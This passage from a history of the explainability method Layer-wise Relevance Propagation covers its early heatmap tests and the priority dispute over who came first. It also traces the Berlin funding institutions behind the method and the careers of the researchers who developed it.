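The larger network also served for pixel-flipping, the paper's one attempt to measure the quality of a heatmap. The test changes the pixels in order of relevance and records how the prediction responds:

1. Compute a heatmap for one digit and one category.
2. Sort the pixels by relevance.
3. Flip them in that order, by multiplying each value by −1, so that black becomes white and white becomes black.
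4. Record the network's scores as the number of flipped pixels grows.

If the heatmap is right, flipping the most relevant pixels first should make the score fall quickly. The researchers ran the main tests on the threes and fours in the test set (1,011 and 983 by their count) and averaged the scores. The score for the correct digit dropped sharply when they flipped the most relevant pixels first, and very slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. Averages over all ten digits showed the same pattern.

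Flipping only blank pixels with high relevance also made the score fall fast, and it turned threes into eights. This is good evidence that the network used the gaps between the strokes. The authors therefore didn't grade heatmaps by how well they match the outline of an object, because a correct heatmap would score lower for showing that a blank area mattered.

Negative relevance worked less well. The researchers computed the evidence that a three was an eight and flipped the pixels with the most negative relevance first, which should remove the evidence against an eight. Within a certain range of flips, the network classified the threes as eights. When they tried to turn fours into nines the same way, the score for nine rose only moderately and the result looked like a noisy blob on a stick.

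The 2015 paper called its analysis "semi-quantitative" and reported the results as curves, with no single number for how far or how fast the scores fell. It also acknowledged that digits mildly favour the method, because networks learn them well and probably rely on the same shapes as people do. Flipping has no obvious equivalent in photographs, since a grey box would hide a flower but barely change a grey road.

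In 2015 they ran the test only on LRP heatmaps, so it could not show that LRP was better than any other method. By 2016, Samek and colleagues had reported that LRP outperformed gradient-based heatmaps on ImageNet photographs, using a version of the test that disturbs regions of the picture.

### A network trained by others

For the last experiment, Bach and colleagues used a 15-layer network that came with Caffe, a deep-learning software package. Its developers had trained it to recognise the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition. Bach's team did not retrain or alter the network, and an ordinary processor was enough to compute the heatmaps, so other researchers could apply LRP to networks they already had.

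The heatmaps were less sharp than those for digits but mostly plausible. For a black widow spider, the network relied on the red markings and parts of the legs, and also on the head, which people hardly notice. For a tabby cat, the fur had positive relevance, and so did the road beneath the cat, which was similar in colour and texture. In a picture of a table lamp, the boldly patterned wallpaper received little relevance. The paper uses this example to show that LRP does more than highlight strong edges.

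They also printed two failures, both photographs of toilet paper, in which the relevance did not pick out anything distinctive. The network's scores for the category were already low in both cases, and they concluded that a weaker classifier yields less convincing heatmaps. This is plausible, but it makes the method hard to fault, because a heatmap that looks wrong may reflect a problem with either the network or the explanation, and you can't tell which from the picture.

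The researchers acknowledged in their discussion that it was unclear how to evaluate a heatmap beyond looking at it, and they offered pixel-flipping only as a starting point. They also described LRP as greedy because it settles the relevance of one layer before considering the next, so some relevance might reach a dead end in the lower layers and be distributed randomly. They called their rules heuristic. Dividing relevance in proportion to each input's contribution seemed sensible, but they had not derived it from any principle and asked whether it could be "analytically justified".

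### Was LRP the first?

BIFOLD's retrospective calls LRP "the first systematic approach to explaining the decisions of neural networks" and later, more carefully, "the first general method for systematically explaining neural network decisions". Fraunhofer's *A look inside neural networks* similarly describes LRP as a technology that makes AI predictions explainable where the reasons had previously been unclear.

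The first version is wrong on any ordinary reading of "systematic", as the 2015 paper's own references show. Setiono and Liu extracted readable rules from neural networks in 1995. In 2003 Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek reviewed and compared several methods for measuring how much each input variable contributes to a network used in ecology. These included partial derivatives, small disturbances of the inputs and analyses of the weights. Derivatives and disturbances can be computed for one input at a time, so they can help explain single decisions even if some of the other methods only describe a network as a whole.

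Two papers from 2013 are even closer to LRP, since both explain what image networks do with a particular picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used the gradient of a category's score with respect to each pixel. Zeiler and Fergus worked backwards from a network's upper layers to the pixels, one layer at a time, as LRP does.

Bach and colleagues explained how LRP differed from both. They objected that Simonyan and colleagues borrowed from the Taylor expansion without specifying the reference point or using the distance from it. In their view, Zeiler and Fergus's method tried to reconstruct the input picture, whereas LRP reconstructs the decision. It also had no rule for conserving a score and applied only to convolutional networks, the standard type for images. In their patent application, Bach and colleagues said it applied only to convolutional networks with rectified neurons.

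These differences give the second version of the claim some support. LRP may well have been the first method to divide a single prediction score among the inputs under a conservation rule and also work for many types of network. It also applied to bag-of-words classifiers and did not require retraining or a differentiable model.

But even this isn't certain. In 2016 Samek and colleagues listed LRP among the "decomposition approaches", which divide a prediction's value among the inputs so that the shares add up to that value. They also included a 2006 method by Poulin and colleagues for additive classifiers and a 2013 paper by Landecker and colleagues on individual classifications by hierarchical networks. The 2015 paper cites neither. If Landecker and colleagues already divided a network's score in this way, LRP's claim to be first depends on the range of models it covers. In 2015 the authors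 claimed less than the institutes did later. They called LRP a "novel concept" and a "general solution", but not the first explanation of a neural network's decisions.

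## Which institutions were built, and who paid for them?

The 2015 paper drew on seven sources of money, and no project named in its funding statement had explanation in its title. Bach and colleagues listed the sources author by author:

| Author | Source of money | Grant number |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | PROSEC project | 16BY1145 |
| Binder and Müller | Federal economics ministry | 01MQ07018 |
| Müller | Federal research ministry, for the Berlin Big Data Center | 01IS14013A |
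| Müller | National Research Foundation of Korea, under the Brain Korea 21 programme | None given |
| Montavon | TU Berlin, as an employee of Müller's group | None given |
| Klauschen | Human Frontier Science Program | RGY0077/2011 |
| Samek | Federal research ministry, for the project Adaptive BCI | 01GQ1115 |

The economics ministry's grant was probably part of THESEUS, which had funded the group's earlier work on labelling photographs. The Korean money presumably came with Müller's second post at Korea University. Montavon had no project grant, but TU Berlin paid him as a member of Müller's group, so he may have been freer than the others to work on a question that no funder had asked about.

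The Berlin Big Data Center (BBDC) is the only project in the table that later became part of a permanent institution. It opened in October 2014, five months after the LRP manuscript was submitted, so its money can have paid only for the revisions. The group seems to have developed LRP largely on grants for related subjects.

By the end of 2015 the list of funders had shrunk to three. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) thanked the German Research Foundation (DFG) for grant MU 987/17-1, the federal research ministry for the BBDC grant, and Korea's Brain Korea 21 Plus programme. Müller was connected to all three. He was the applicant for the DFG grant, as the letters "MU" in its number show, one of BBDC's two leaders, and the holder of the post in Korea. The DFG grant may be the project on deep networks that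 he began in 2012. His younger co-authors were working on a new and unproven topic, and for this paper at least they relied on money he had raised.

### A machine learning group at a telecommunications institute

Samek started a machine learning group at Fraunhofer HHI in 2014, the year he completed his doctorate. Bach had joined him there by the time the LRP paper came out. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Wojciech Samek appointed Professor of Machine Learning and Communication at TU Berlin* (2022), the group kept growing and became a regular department in 2021.

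BIFOLD reported at the time that HHI wanted its new Artificial Intelligence department to bring more of its research to industry, such as its work on explainable AI and the compression of neural networks. Compression suited HHI because the institute has long worked on video, which is impractical to store or send uncompressed. A large neural network is also a big file, and compressing it makes it easier to send to a phone or a car. Samek's team helped develop MPEG-7 NNR, an international standard for compressing neural networks.

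This second line of work, on compression, probably made the department easier to justify than explainability alone would have. It also makes the department's output harder to interpret. HHI credited Samek and his team with 12 patent registrations by May 2022, but that number includes compression patents, so it is a poor measure of LRP's commercial value.

TU Berlin appointed Samek Professor of Machine Learning and Communication, effective 1 May 2022, and he continued to head the department at HHI. In the BIFOLD interview *I want to move beyond purely 'Explaining' AI*, he said his chair's three research areas were explainable and trustworthy AI, compression, and federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. He wanted to use explanations to make models more robust and, eventually, to audit them.

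The double post helps both institutions. German universities award doctorates and Fraunhofer institutes do not, so a department head who is also a professor can recruit doctoral students to HHI and supervise them through to the degree. Samek had supervised several theses before his appointment. TU Berlin gained a professor who already ran a research department.

### How Fraunhofer institutes are financed

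Fraunhofer institutes earn most of their money from company contracts, licences and public grants. The federal and state governments provide the rest, known as base funding, in a ratio of 90 to 10. Fraunhofer's *Finances* includes figures for the whole society in 2025, from which one can work out roughly where each 100 euros of its operating budget for contract research came from:

| Source | Euros |
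|---|---|
| Companies | 31 |
| Federal and state project grants | 30 |
| EU and other project income | 10 |
| Base funding | 29 |

These figures are averages over dozens of institutes, and those for HHI or Samek's department could be quite different. But Fraunhofer judges all its institutes partly by how much outside income they earn. When a project ends, a department head has to find another or lose staff.

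The mix also changes from year to year. In 2025 Fraunhofer's project income from the federal government fell by 11%, to 755 million euros, while its income from industry rose by 11%, to 966 million. The total remained stable, but the source matters to researchers because a ministry may pay for a general method that anyone can use, whereas a company usually wants a solution to its own problem. A group funded by both has good reason to present LRP as a tool for medicine and manufacturing as well as a theory.

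Losing grants would have hurt Samek's department more than Müller's chair. The chair had a permanent professorship, so it would have survived a few years without grants, though with far fewer people.

### Two centres, the same two professors

The federal research ministry announced BBDC in March 2014 at CeBIT, a computer trade fair. *BMBF sets up a big data center of excellence* (Soto, 2014) lists Volker Markl as the centre's spokesman and Müller as his deputy. Markl heads the database group at TU Berlin, and BBDC was meant to combine his field with Müller's.

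The ministry founded a sister centre in Dresden and Leipzig in the same year. According to *Gathering expertise to fight data overload* (2014), the two centres together received roughly 10 million euros. TU Dresden's *Startschuss für das Big-Data-Kompetenzzentrum "ScaDS Dresden/Leipzig"* (2014) puts the Dresden and Leipzig centre's share at more than 5 million over four years, which leaves a little under 5 million for Berlin.

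The Berlin Big Data Center (BBDC) funded some of the Berlin group's research on explanation, but explainability was a small part of its work. Fraunhofer HHI's *Berlin Big Data Center (Phase 2)* describes a centre for organising and analysing very large amounts of data, with applications in materials research, medicine and online markets for information. In its second phase, from October 2018 to September 2021, BBDC turned to varied data sources and continuous data streams. HHI lists three publications under the project, all from 2016 or 2017, before the second phase began. One is about tracking objects in video and another is about hash codes. The third, whose authors include Lapuschkin, Müller and Samek, is about interpretable recognition of human actions in compressed video.

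The Berlin Center for Machine Learning (BZML) came closer to the group's own subject. TU Berlin (2018) announced in October 2018 that the research ministry would fund it with about 8.5 million euros over four years, backdated to 1 August. This time Müller was the spokesman and Markl his deputy. The centre had four areas of work:

- the theory and algorithms of machine learning
- new scientific and technical applications
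- original research in biomedicine, communication and the digital humanities
- making machine learning methods understandable, so that industry and science could adopt them

Three years after the LRP paper, explanation had become an official goal of a federally funded centre in Berlin. The stated reason was that the ministry wanted applications, and methods nobody can understand are harder to put to use. TU Berlin did not announce how the money was divided among the centre's four areas, which overlap too much for the funding to be separated easily. An equal split would have given explanation about 2 million euros over four years.

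DZHK, the German Centre for Cardiovascular Research, listed a dozen institutions as partners in BZML, including HHI, the Charité, all of Berlin's large universities and the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. HHI's inclusion suggests that Samek's group could benefit from the centre as well as Müller's. DZHK also mentioned a much larger sum, 30 million euros over four to seven years. This probably covers all four machine learning centres that the ministry was setting up in Germany at the time, since four centres at 8.5 million each would cost 34 million.

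### From projects to a permanent budget

BBDC and BZML both had temporary project funding for a set purpose. Their leaders needed something to follow it, and the federal government's national AI strategy provided the opportunity.

In January 2020 the federal research ministry and the state of Berlin announced that the two centres would merge into BIFOLD. Bernstein Network's *Novel cutting-edge AI research Centre in Berlin is funded with millions* (2020) reported that the ministry was adding 18 million euros to the money already promised to the centres, bringing the federal total for 2019 to 2022 to more than 32 million. The state promised eight new AI professorships at TU Berlin and the Free University of Berlin, and had set aside 3.5 million euros for them in its budget at the time.

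Markl and Müller, who had led both centres together, became co-directors of the new institute after the merger. The old projects did not stop at once either. Humboldt University lists its part in BZML, a *Verbundprojekt* (joint project), as running until December 2022.

BIFOLD as an organisation is better dated to 2020 than to 2019. The funding announcement in January 2020 described the merger as still to come, and BIFOLD's *Multi-Million funding for AI research "Made In Berlin"* says that the institute emerged that year. Some accounts give 2019, probably because the funding period started then.

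Project funding for BIFOLD would have run out in 2022. By then it had become one of five university centres for AI in Germany with institutional funding, a standing yearly budget with no end date. The change took place in three steps:

1. On 13 November 2020, the federal government and five states agreed in the Joint Science Conference, the body in which they coordinate research funding, to establish the centres permanently.
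2. On 17 December 2021, after a scientific review, a committee of the federal government and the states set the level of funding.
3. On 1 July 2022, the permanent funding began.

BIFOLD receives 22 million euros a year, half from the federal government and half from Berlin. It is one of five centres that share about 100 million euros. Each was to receive between 19.2 and 22 million a year from 2023, so BIFOLD's funding is at the top of the range.

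The sums since 2014 compare as follows:

| Institution | Period | Sum in euros | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBDC, first phase | From October 2014 | Just under 5 million (estimate) | About 1.2 million over four years |
| BZML | From August 2018 | 8.5 million | 2.1 million |
| BIFOLD, project funding | 2019–2022 | Over 32 million | 8 million |
| BIFOLD, institutional funding | From July 2022 | No fixed total | 22 million |

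The rows overlap, because the 32 million includes money that the ministry had already promised to BBDC and BZML. Even so, funding clearly grew, and most of the last increase came from the state of Berlin. Berlin had previously contributed mainly professorships, but it began to pay 11 million euros a year of its own, while federal money rose from an average of about 8 million a year to 11 million.

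The government wanted several strong AI centres around the country, and Berlin already had two federally funded projects with experienced leaders. The centres in Munich, Tübingen, Dortmund and Bonn, and Dresden and Leipzig received permanent funding under the same agreement but are not known for relevance propagation, so it would be wrong to read BIFOLD's budget as a reward for LRP. The group's reputation for explainable AI may have helped in the scientific review, but BIFOLD's size and the range of its research probably counted for more.

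### How BIFOLD grew

BIFOLD expanded quickly once it had a permanent budget. Fraunhofer HHI's *Strong in research & excellently connected* (2025) reports that BIFOLD grew from 87 employees in 2022 to almost 240 in September 2025, including 92 doctoral students. (BIFOLD's general description gives a figure of more than 150, which is probably older.) Over the same period, BIFOLD gained five professorships, four at TU Berlin and one at the Charité, and it planned three more for 2026.

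Most of these jobs are temporary, even though the budget is permanent. Doctoral students make up almost two fifths of the staff, and they normally leave within a few years. The institute can now replace them more reliably. Under project funding, a professor could offer a post only for as long as the grant lasted, and the end of a grant could break up a team whose members had learned to work together.

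Teaching grew too. Müller told Berlin's senator for economic affairs, Franziska Giffey, that his institute's lectures had attracted at most 60 students in the 2010s, and that some courses now had up to 1,000. Geraldine Rauch, the president of TU Berlin, gave a higher figure in a September 2022 speech reported in BIFOLD's *More AI for Berlin*. She said that about 1,800 students attended the introductory lecture in data management and machine learning each year. The two may have been counting different things, but both figures suggest that a chair in this field now teaches far more people than it did when Müller arrived in 2006. High student numbers give a university a reason to keep a subject even if research grants fall.

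Giffey was visiting what its members call the Berlin AI Square, a cluster of institutions on and around Salzufer, a street in the Charlottenburg district. BIFOLD, HHI and the Berlin branches of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the national metrology institute (PTB) are all there, within a few hundred metres of each other. Several companies have settled nearby, and BIFOLD spin-offs presented their products during the visit.

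The cluster appears to be mainly a name for nearby institutions that already cooperate, and the announcement mentions no joint budget. But the short distances matter to people who hold posts at two of these institutions, as Samek does, and to doctoral students who work at one and have a supervisor at another.

HHI used the occasion to demonstrate LRP, published ten years earlier, as a contribution to trustworthy AI in medicine and industry. Ralf Schäfer, the institute's deputy director and the group's old contact from the THESEUS project, represented the institute's research there.

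### How much of the money went to explainable AI?

The announcements of BBDC, BZML and BIFOLD give no separate sum for explainable AI, and the budgets cover far more than that field. For example, TU Berlin's *10 Stellen* advertised ten doctoral posts at BIFOLD, with applications due by 13 February 2026. The groups with openings included data integration, data management for machine learning, big data engineering, Earth observation and data streams. On the machine learning side, they included Müller's group and one for computer security. Even a post in Müller's group might not involve explanation, since he also works on applications in chemistry and medicine.

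One can't calculate what LRP has cost, and dividing BIFOLD's budget by its number of groups would give a falsely precise figure. But the Berlin group did not need a separate budget for research on explanation, because someone with a post in machine learning could work on it alongside other topics, as most of the authors had done in 2014.

In the United States, by contrast, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, devised a programme specifically for explainable AI in 2015, the year of the LRP paper. The research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the site of the programme's software toolkit. The programme had three parts: building explainable models and interfaces, studying the psychology of explanation, and evaluating the results on problems in data analysis and autonomous systems.

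DARPA selected eleven teams to build explainable systems. It planned 18 months of demonstrations on test problems each team could choose, then 30 months of comparison on common problems set by the government. This design had an advantage over the Berlin arrangement because teams had to show that their explanations helped people on problems they had not chosen. The funding for BZML and BIFOLD came with no comparable test for explanation methods, at least according to the published announcements.

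But a programme of this kind ends on schedule, even if the research is going well. When DARPA's programme ended in 2021, its teams had to find other money or other subjects. In Berlin, BZML's funding was due to end a year later, but permanent funding for BIFOLD was already on the way, and the researchers could carry on under the same directors.

The costs are hard to compare because DARPA's published figures, like BIFOLD's budget, cover much more than explainable AI. DARPA's budget request for 2020, *Information & Communications Technology*, shows 69.2 million dollars for 2018 and 96.9 million for 2019 under "artificial intelligence and human-machine symbiosis". DARPA may well have spent more on explanation in four years than Berlin did, since it was paying for so many teams at once, but the difference that matters for the Berlin group is how long the funding lasted.

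The expertise DARPA paid for may have survived the end of its programme, because many of its teams were at universities, where a professor can continue the work after a grant ends, as Müller did between his projects. The toolkit also outlived the programme. But DARPA did not create a standing institute that could keep hiring people in the field.

### New posts and tighter budgets in 2026

In April 2026, three professors became deputies to Markl and Müller, who remained BIFOLD's co-directors (BIFOLD, 2026). The new deputies were Begüm Demir, who analyses satellite data; Konrad Rieck, who works on computer security; and Alexander Meyer, a heart surgeon who develops AI for patient care. All three use machine learning, but none specialises mainly in explaining it.

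TU Berlin was also recruiting for two permanent chairs at BIFOLD, probably the two that the institute had planned for 2026. Both are at W3, the highest pay grade for German professors, and have a reduced teaching load so that the holders can concentrate on research. TU Berlin's *University professorship (pay scale W3)* advertised a chair in the theoretical foundations of deep learning, with a deadline of 12 January. *University professorship (pay scale W3) in the field of "Deep Learning"* advertised the other, with a deadline of 27 January.

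Neither advertisement lists explainable AI among the possible research fields, although a researcher in that area could apply under a heading such as "deep learning and human cognition". Neither describes the person appointed as Müller's successor. BIFOLD's page *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller* still lists him as a director and holder of the machine learning chair.

The state of Berlin, which pays half of BIFOLD's budget, has become a less reliable funder of its universities. In December 2024 its parliament cut funding that the state had promised them in multi-year contracts, and the universities spent much of the following year renegotiating. HfM Berlin's *Amendments to higher education agreements signed* (2026), from one of the city's music academies, calls the decision "unprecedented and a breach of trust". The amended contracts, signed on 11 February 2026, allow for funding increases from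 2026 to 2028, but well below the 5% a year originally agreed.

These contracts cover the universities' general budgets and need not affect the 22 million euros for BIFOLD, which fall under a separate agreement with the federal government. But TU Berlin's general budget pays for much that the group depends on, including ordinary university posts like the one Montavon held when he worked on LRP. The dispute also shows that the state can go back on a signed funding promise. BIFOLD's agreement gives it some protection, since Berlin would have to deal with the federal government as well as its universities to pay less.

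## Who was trained in Berlin, and where did they go?

Most posts in the Berlin group are temporary, so it has had to keep training new researchers as others leave. Those researchers fall loosely into three generations. The first completed doctorates on other subjects before the 2015 paper. The second developed LRP and its uses, and the third, mostly employed at HHI, works on explanations in terms of human concepts and on language models. Leila Arras started with the second generation but now also studies language models.

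### Doctorates before LRP

Müller wrote his doctoral thesis on sparsely connected neural networks, under Wolfram Menzel in Karlsruhe. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public database of who supervised whom, lists 24 doctoral students under him, who finished between 2001 and 2019. The list leaves out Montavon, although Müller examined his thesis, and it appears to misspell Samek as "Samen", next to a form of his earlier surname. Binder and Lapuschkin are also missing, but because the list has gaps, their absence is weak evidence about who supervised them.

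Three members of the group have finished doctorates that records connect to Müller. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Name | Thesis | Year | Examiners | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grégoire Montavon | *On Layer-Wise Representations in Deep Neural Networks* | 2013 | Müller, Yoshua Bengio, Léon Bottou | Researcher in Müller's group |
| Wojciech Samek | *On robust spatial filtering of EEG in nonstationary environments* | 2014 | Probably Müller, Cuntai Guan and Fabien Lotte | Head of the machine learning group at HHI |
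| Maximilian Alber | — | 2019 | — (Müller supervised) | — |

Montavon (2013), in *On Layer-Wise Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, studied how a network's representation of a task changes from layer to layer. Each layer turns the input into a new list of numbers. Montavon used kernels to measure how many dimensions of that list the task requires and how much noise, or unexplained error, remains. A layer that represents the task well needs few dimensions and leaves little noise.

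This was good preparation for LRP, which also works through a network layer by layer. But the analysis describes the representation as a whole and does not explain single predictions. The DFG's project record, *Learning Concepts in Deep Networks*, lists the thesis among the project's results, along with a 2013 article on kernel methods by Montavon, Müller and two others that has "explanation" in its title. Montavon defended his thesis on 29 October 2013, the year before the group submitted the LRP paper.

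Samek (2014), in *On robust spatial filtering of EEG in nonstationary environments*, worked on a different problem. Each electrode of a brain–computer interface picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the brain, as well as from the eyes and muscles. A spatial filter combines the electrodes into one more useful signal:

y(t) = Σ(c) w(c)x(c,t)

Here x(c,t) is the reading of electrode c at time t, and w(c) is the weight the filter gives it. A common method chooses the weights so that the variance of y differs as much as possible between two mental states, such as imagining moving the left hand and imagining moving the right.

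Variance is very sensitive to outliers. The readings 1, −1, 1 and −1 have an average square of 1, but if a blink adds a fifth reading of 10, the average rises to 20.8. The filter may then fit the blink instead of the brain activity. Brain signals can also be "nonstationary", meaning they change during a session, so a filter that worked at the start may fail later.

In a 2016 summary of the thesis, Samek listed several remedies, including constraints on the filter and a more robust way of estimating its parameters. He also proposed algorithms based on robust divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ while giving outliers less influence. This work did not explain classifiers' predictions, but it gave Samek experience with learning algorithms that go wrong because of artefacts. The LRP paper later cited this danger as a reason for explaining predictions.

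The outside examiners' fields matched these subjects. Bengio and Bottou were prominent in deep learning, and Bottou had written *Efficient BackProp* with Müller in the 1990s. The German National Library's record of Samek's thesis lists Guan and Lotte without their roles, but both specialise in brain–computer interfaces and were probably examiners.

### A university degree from a Fraunhofer job

Doctoral students in German computer science are usually employees, and they train mostly by doing research and writing a thesis. Their employer doesn't have to be the university that awards the degree, so a student can work at Fraunhofer HHI and submit the thesis to TU Berlin.

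The title page of Montavon's thesis shows how TU Berlin examines a doctorate. The faculty of electrical engineering and computer science approved the thesis, three reviewers assessed it, and another professor, Manfred Opper, chaired the committee. The candidate must also defend the work orally.

Arras is an example of the joint arrangement. According to BIFOLD's *Leila Arras*, she is a doctoral researcher employed at HHI and a member of the BIFOLD Graduate School, with a master's degree from TU Berlin. HHI pays her and gives her a research group to work in, and the graduate school connects her with doctoral students elsewhere in Berlin. Such a job provides practical problems to work on, but project deadlines can compete with the thesis. Arras was already publishing on interpreting text models in 2016, though she may have begun her doctorate later.

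Müller's students had used a similar arrangement long before HHI had a machine learning group. Six of the students the Genealogy Project lists finished before 2006, while he was running his department at GMD FIRST. Three received their degrees from Potsdam and three from TU Berlin, where he also lectured. A chapter on image annotation by Binder, Samek and Müller lists both Binder and Samek at Fraunhofer FIRST and TU Berlin, so Samek was already used to working at a Fraunhofer institute and a university at once when he moved to HHI.

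Supervision also linked TU Berlin and HHI. Bermúdez Schettino's master's thesis at TU Berlin, *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2022), studied how to choose LRP's settings. Montavon supervised the work. Müller was the first examiner, and the second was Thomas Wiegand, who held a chair at TU Berlin and headed HHI. Senior people from both institutions therefore judged work on LRP together, though a master's thesis does not prove that doctorates follow the same pattern.

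The group also appears to share the supervision of doctoral students, judging by the author lists of its papers. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author has often supervised it. Lapuschkin was first author of several of the main LRP papers up to 2019 and has often been last author since 2020, according to Fraunhofer HHI's list of his publications. Reduan Achtibat, Maximilian Dreyer, Frederik Pahde and Leander Weber were each first author of a 2023 paper that listed Samek second to last and Lapuschkin last.

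Other papers have senior authors from both institutions. Christopher Anders of TU Berlin led a 2022 paper whose last three authors were Samek, Müller and Lapuschkin, and Johanna Vielhaben led a 2023 paper with Lapuschkin, Montavon and Samek. Author order is only indirect evidence of supervision, and none of these papers shows who will examine a thesis. But a student in the group can evidently get advice from several people who have worked on LRP since it began.

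### Finished and unfinished doctorates

Lapuschkin had completed his doctorate by March 2026, when Fraunhofer HHI's staff list gave him the title Dr. rer. nat., the German doctorate in natural sciences. His earliest listed publication, from 2014, was about detecting anomalies in cloud-based media applications, not about images or explanation. He wrote it under the name Sebastian Bach with Guido Schwenk, another of Müller's doctoral students. He has since gone from junior author to joint head of HHI's explainable AI group with Samek.

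The same staff list gives doctoral titles for others but not for Achtibat, Arras, Dreyer, Pahde, Vielhaben or Weber, so these six had probably not finished their doctorates, unless the list was out of date. All six were still at HHI, so it is too early to judge where the third generation will go.

Only one of the 26 people listed below the two heads had a doctorate. Some of the others may be engineers or student assistants, but the group clearly has few experienced researchers between its leaders and its junior staff. It therefore depends on Samek and Lapuschkin, and could lose much of its practical knowledge of LRP within a few years as people finish their degrees and their contracts end.

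### The graduate schools

A graduate school in Germany usually offers courses, contacts and sometimes scholarships to doctoral students from several institutions, while a university awards the degree. The Berlin group has connections to at least six such programmes:

| Programme | Run or funded by | Connection to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Research Training Group 1589 | DFG | Gave Samek a scholarship in 2010 |
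| BIFOLD Graduate School | BIFOLD | Arras is a member |
| BIOQIC | DFG | Samek is associated faculty |
| HEIBRiDS, for data science | Helmholtz Association and Berlin partners | Samek is on the executive board |
| ELIZA, for AI | German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) | Samek is on the executive board |
| LIFE, on the human life course | Max Planck Society | Müller is on the Berlin faculty |

Samek's connections are listed in Fraunhofer HHI's *Wojciech Samek* and his BIFOLD profile, and Müller's are on the LIFE school's faculty page. These connections are very different. The DFG scholarship helped pay for a future LRP author's training, and Arras's membership connects a current HHI student with BIFOLD. A board seat shows influence and may bring in applicants, but it does not show that the school has trained anyone in explainable AI.

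These programmes also cover much more than machine learning methods. LIFE, for instance, is mainly for researchers who study human development. A psychologist who meets Müller there may learn to use an explanation method without joining the group. This spreads the method but doesn't replace researchers who leave.

### Staying, going abroad and going to industry

Samek built his career mostly in Berlin. He studied computer science at Humboldt University from 2004 to 2010, with periods at Heriot-Watt University and the University of Edinburgh, and was a visiting researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center. In 2014 he completed his doctorate at TU Berlin with the highest distinction and started the group at HHI. According to an author's note, in 2016 he was also an associated researcher at the Berlin Big Data Center, which Müller helped to lead.

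By the time TU Berlin made Samek a professor in 2022, he had built his own department at HHI. German universities are generally reluctant to appoint their own former students straight to professorships, because they worry about favouritism and a narrow range of ideas. Samek's eight years at a separate institute may have made the appointment easier to defend. They also let him become independent of Müller without leaving the city or giving up their joint research.

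Binder went further away, leaving Berlin for Singapore within about a year and a half of the 2015 LRP paper's publication. That paper listed addresses for him at TU Berlin and in Singapore. When Samek and colleagues published their short account of LRP in November 2016, it listed only the Singapore address.

Binder, one of the group's two first authors, continued to collaborate with Berlin after he left. Lapuschkin's publication list includes six papers from 2020 to 2022 with Binder as last author. Jiamei Sun led four of them, on image captions and on learning from few examples, with Lapuschkin and Samek among the co-authors. Binder had apparently begun to supervise work on LRP himself, with the Berlin researchers still taking part.

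According to his speaker profile for Berlin Science Week, Müller spent sabbaticals in 2020–21 and 2024–25 at Google Brain and its successor, Google DeepMind, where he led a team as a principal researcher. His permanent chair allowed him to return to academia each time. A doctoral student on a fixed-term contract who joins a company has no post to return to, so Müller's sabbaticals are weak evidence of how easily younger members could do the same.

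### Did 29 of Müller's former researchers become full professors?

By one count, 29 of Müller's former doctoral or postdoctoral researchers had become full professors by 2017. The count comes without names or a definition of "full professor", so readers can't check it person by person, but they can still test whether it is plausible.

Of the 24 students listed by the Genealogy Project, 22 had finished by 2017. Nine of these received their doctorates between 2014 and 2016, and it is very unlikely that many of them were full professors so soon. Even if the other 13 were all full professors, they would account for fewer than half of the 29. The rest of the 29 would have to be postdoctoral researchers or doctoral students missing from the database.

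There were many of both. Bernhard Schölkopf and Alexander Smola, who became leading researchers in kernel methods, worked in Müller's group in its early years, but neither is on the list. In a biography for EMBC, a biomedical engineering conference, Müller said he directly supervised 30 full-time researchers. A group of that size could well have produced 29 professors over more than two decades, but the exact number is unconfirmed.

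The later Berlin Science Week profile puts the total at 49 former students or postdocs who "became Professors". The profile does not specify full professors, so the increase does not necessarily mean that 20 more people reached that rank after 2017. Germany has several grades of professor, and other countries use the title differently.

Both numbers include people from all of Müller's fields, among them brain–computer interfaces, chemistry and the theory of kernel methods, so neither measures the success of explainable AI. Konrad Rieck, for example, the computer security researcher who is now one of Müller's deputies, completed his doctorate with him in 2009, six years before the LRP paper.

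At least two of the younger researchers who wrote the 2015 paper, Samek and Montavon, have become professors. BIFOLD referred to both as professors in November 2022, when it reported a prize for their work with Müller. Montavon was still listed as "Dr." on the title page of Bermúdez Schettino's thesis that August, nearly nine years after defending his own.

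## How did one method grow into a research programme?

The July 2015 paper left open how to judge a heatmap and how to justify the rules for passing relevance down. By the end of that year, the group had published a first answer to each question. The group then extended LRP to text, used it to find classifiers that relied on accidental cues, and from 2022 studied what the neurons between input and output had learned.

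### Comparing heatmaps

In September 2015, Samek, Binder and colleagues released *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (published in a journal in 2017), which compared LRP with its two closest predecessors. One was Simonyan and colleagues' gradient method, known as sensitivity analysis. The other was Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution, which discards negative evidence and, except in the pooling layers, ignores how active each neuron was for a given image.

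Pixel-flipping in its first form worked only for black and white pixels. For colour photographs, the researchers replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant square. They then calculated how far the score had fallen on average:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ(k = 0 to L) [f(x(0)) − f(x(k))]

Here x(0) is the original picture, x(k) is the picture after k replacements, and L is the total number of replacements. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and the researchers averaged it over all test pictures. Suppose one heatmap's order lowers the score from 10 to 6, 4 and 3 over three replacements. The AOPC is then (0 + 4 + 6 + 7)/4 = 4.25. If another heatmap's order lowers the score only to 9, 8 and 5, the AOPC is 2, so that heatmap is worse at showing what the network relied on.

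The Berlin group ran the test on 5,040 pictures from each of three collections: ImageNet, which shows mostly objects, and MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes. It used networks that other researchers had trained and left them unchanged. The group replaced the first 100 squares, or 15.7% of each picture, with random colours, and repeated this ten times to even out the colours' effect.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than replacing squares in random order. The researchers thought this was because the network had been trained on a different collection, since gradients are less reliable for pictures unlike the training data.

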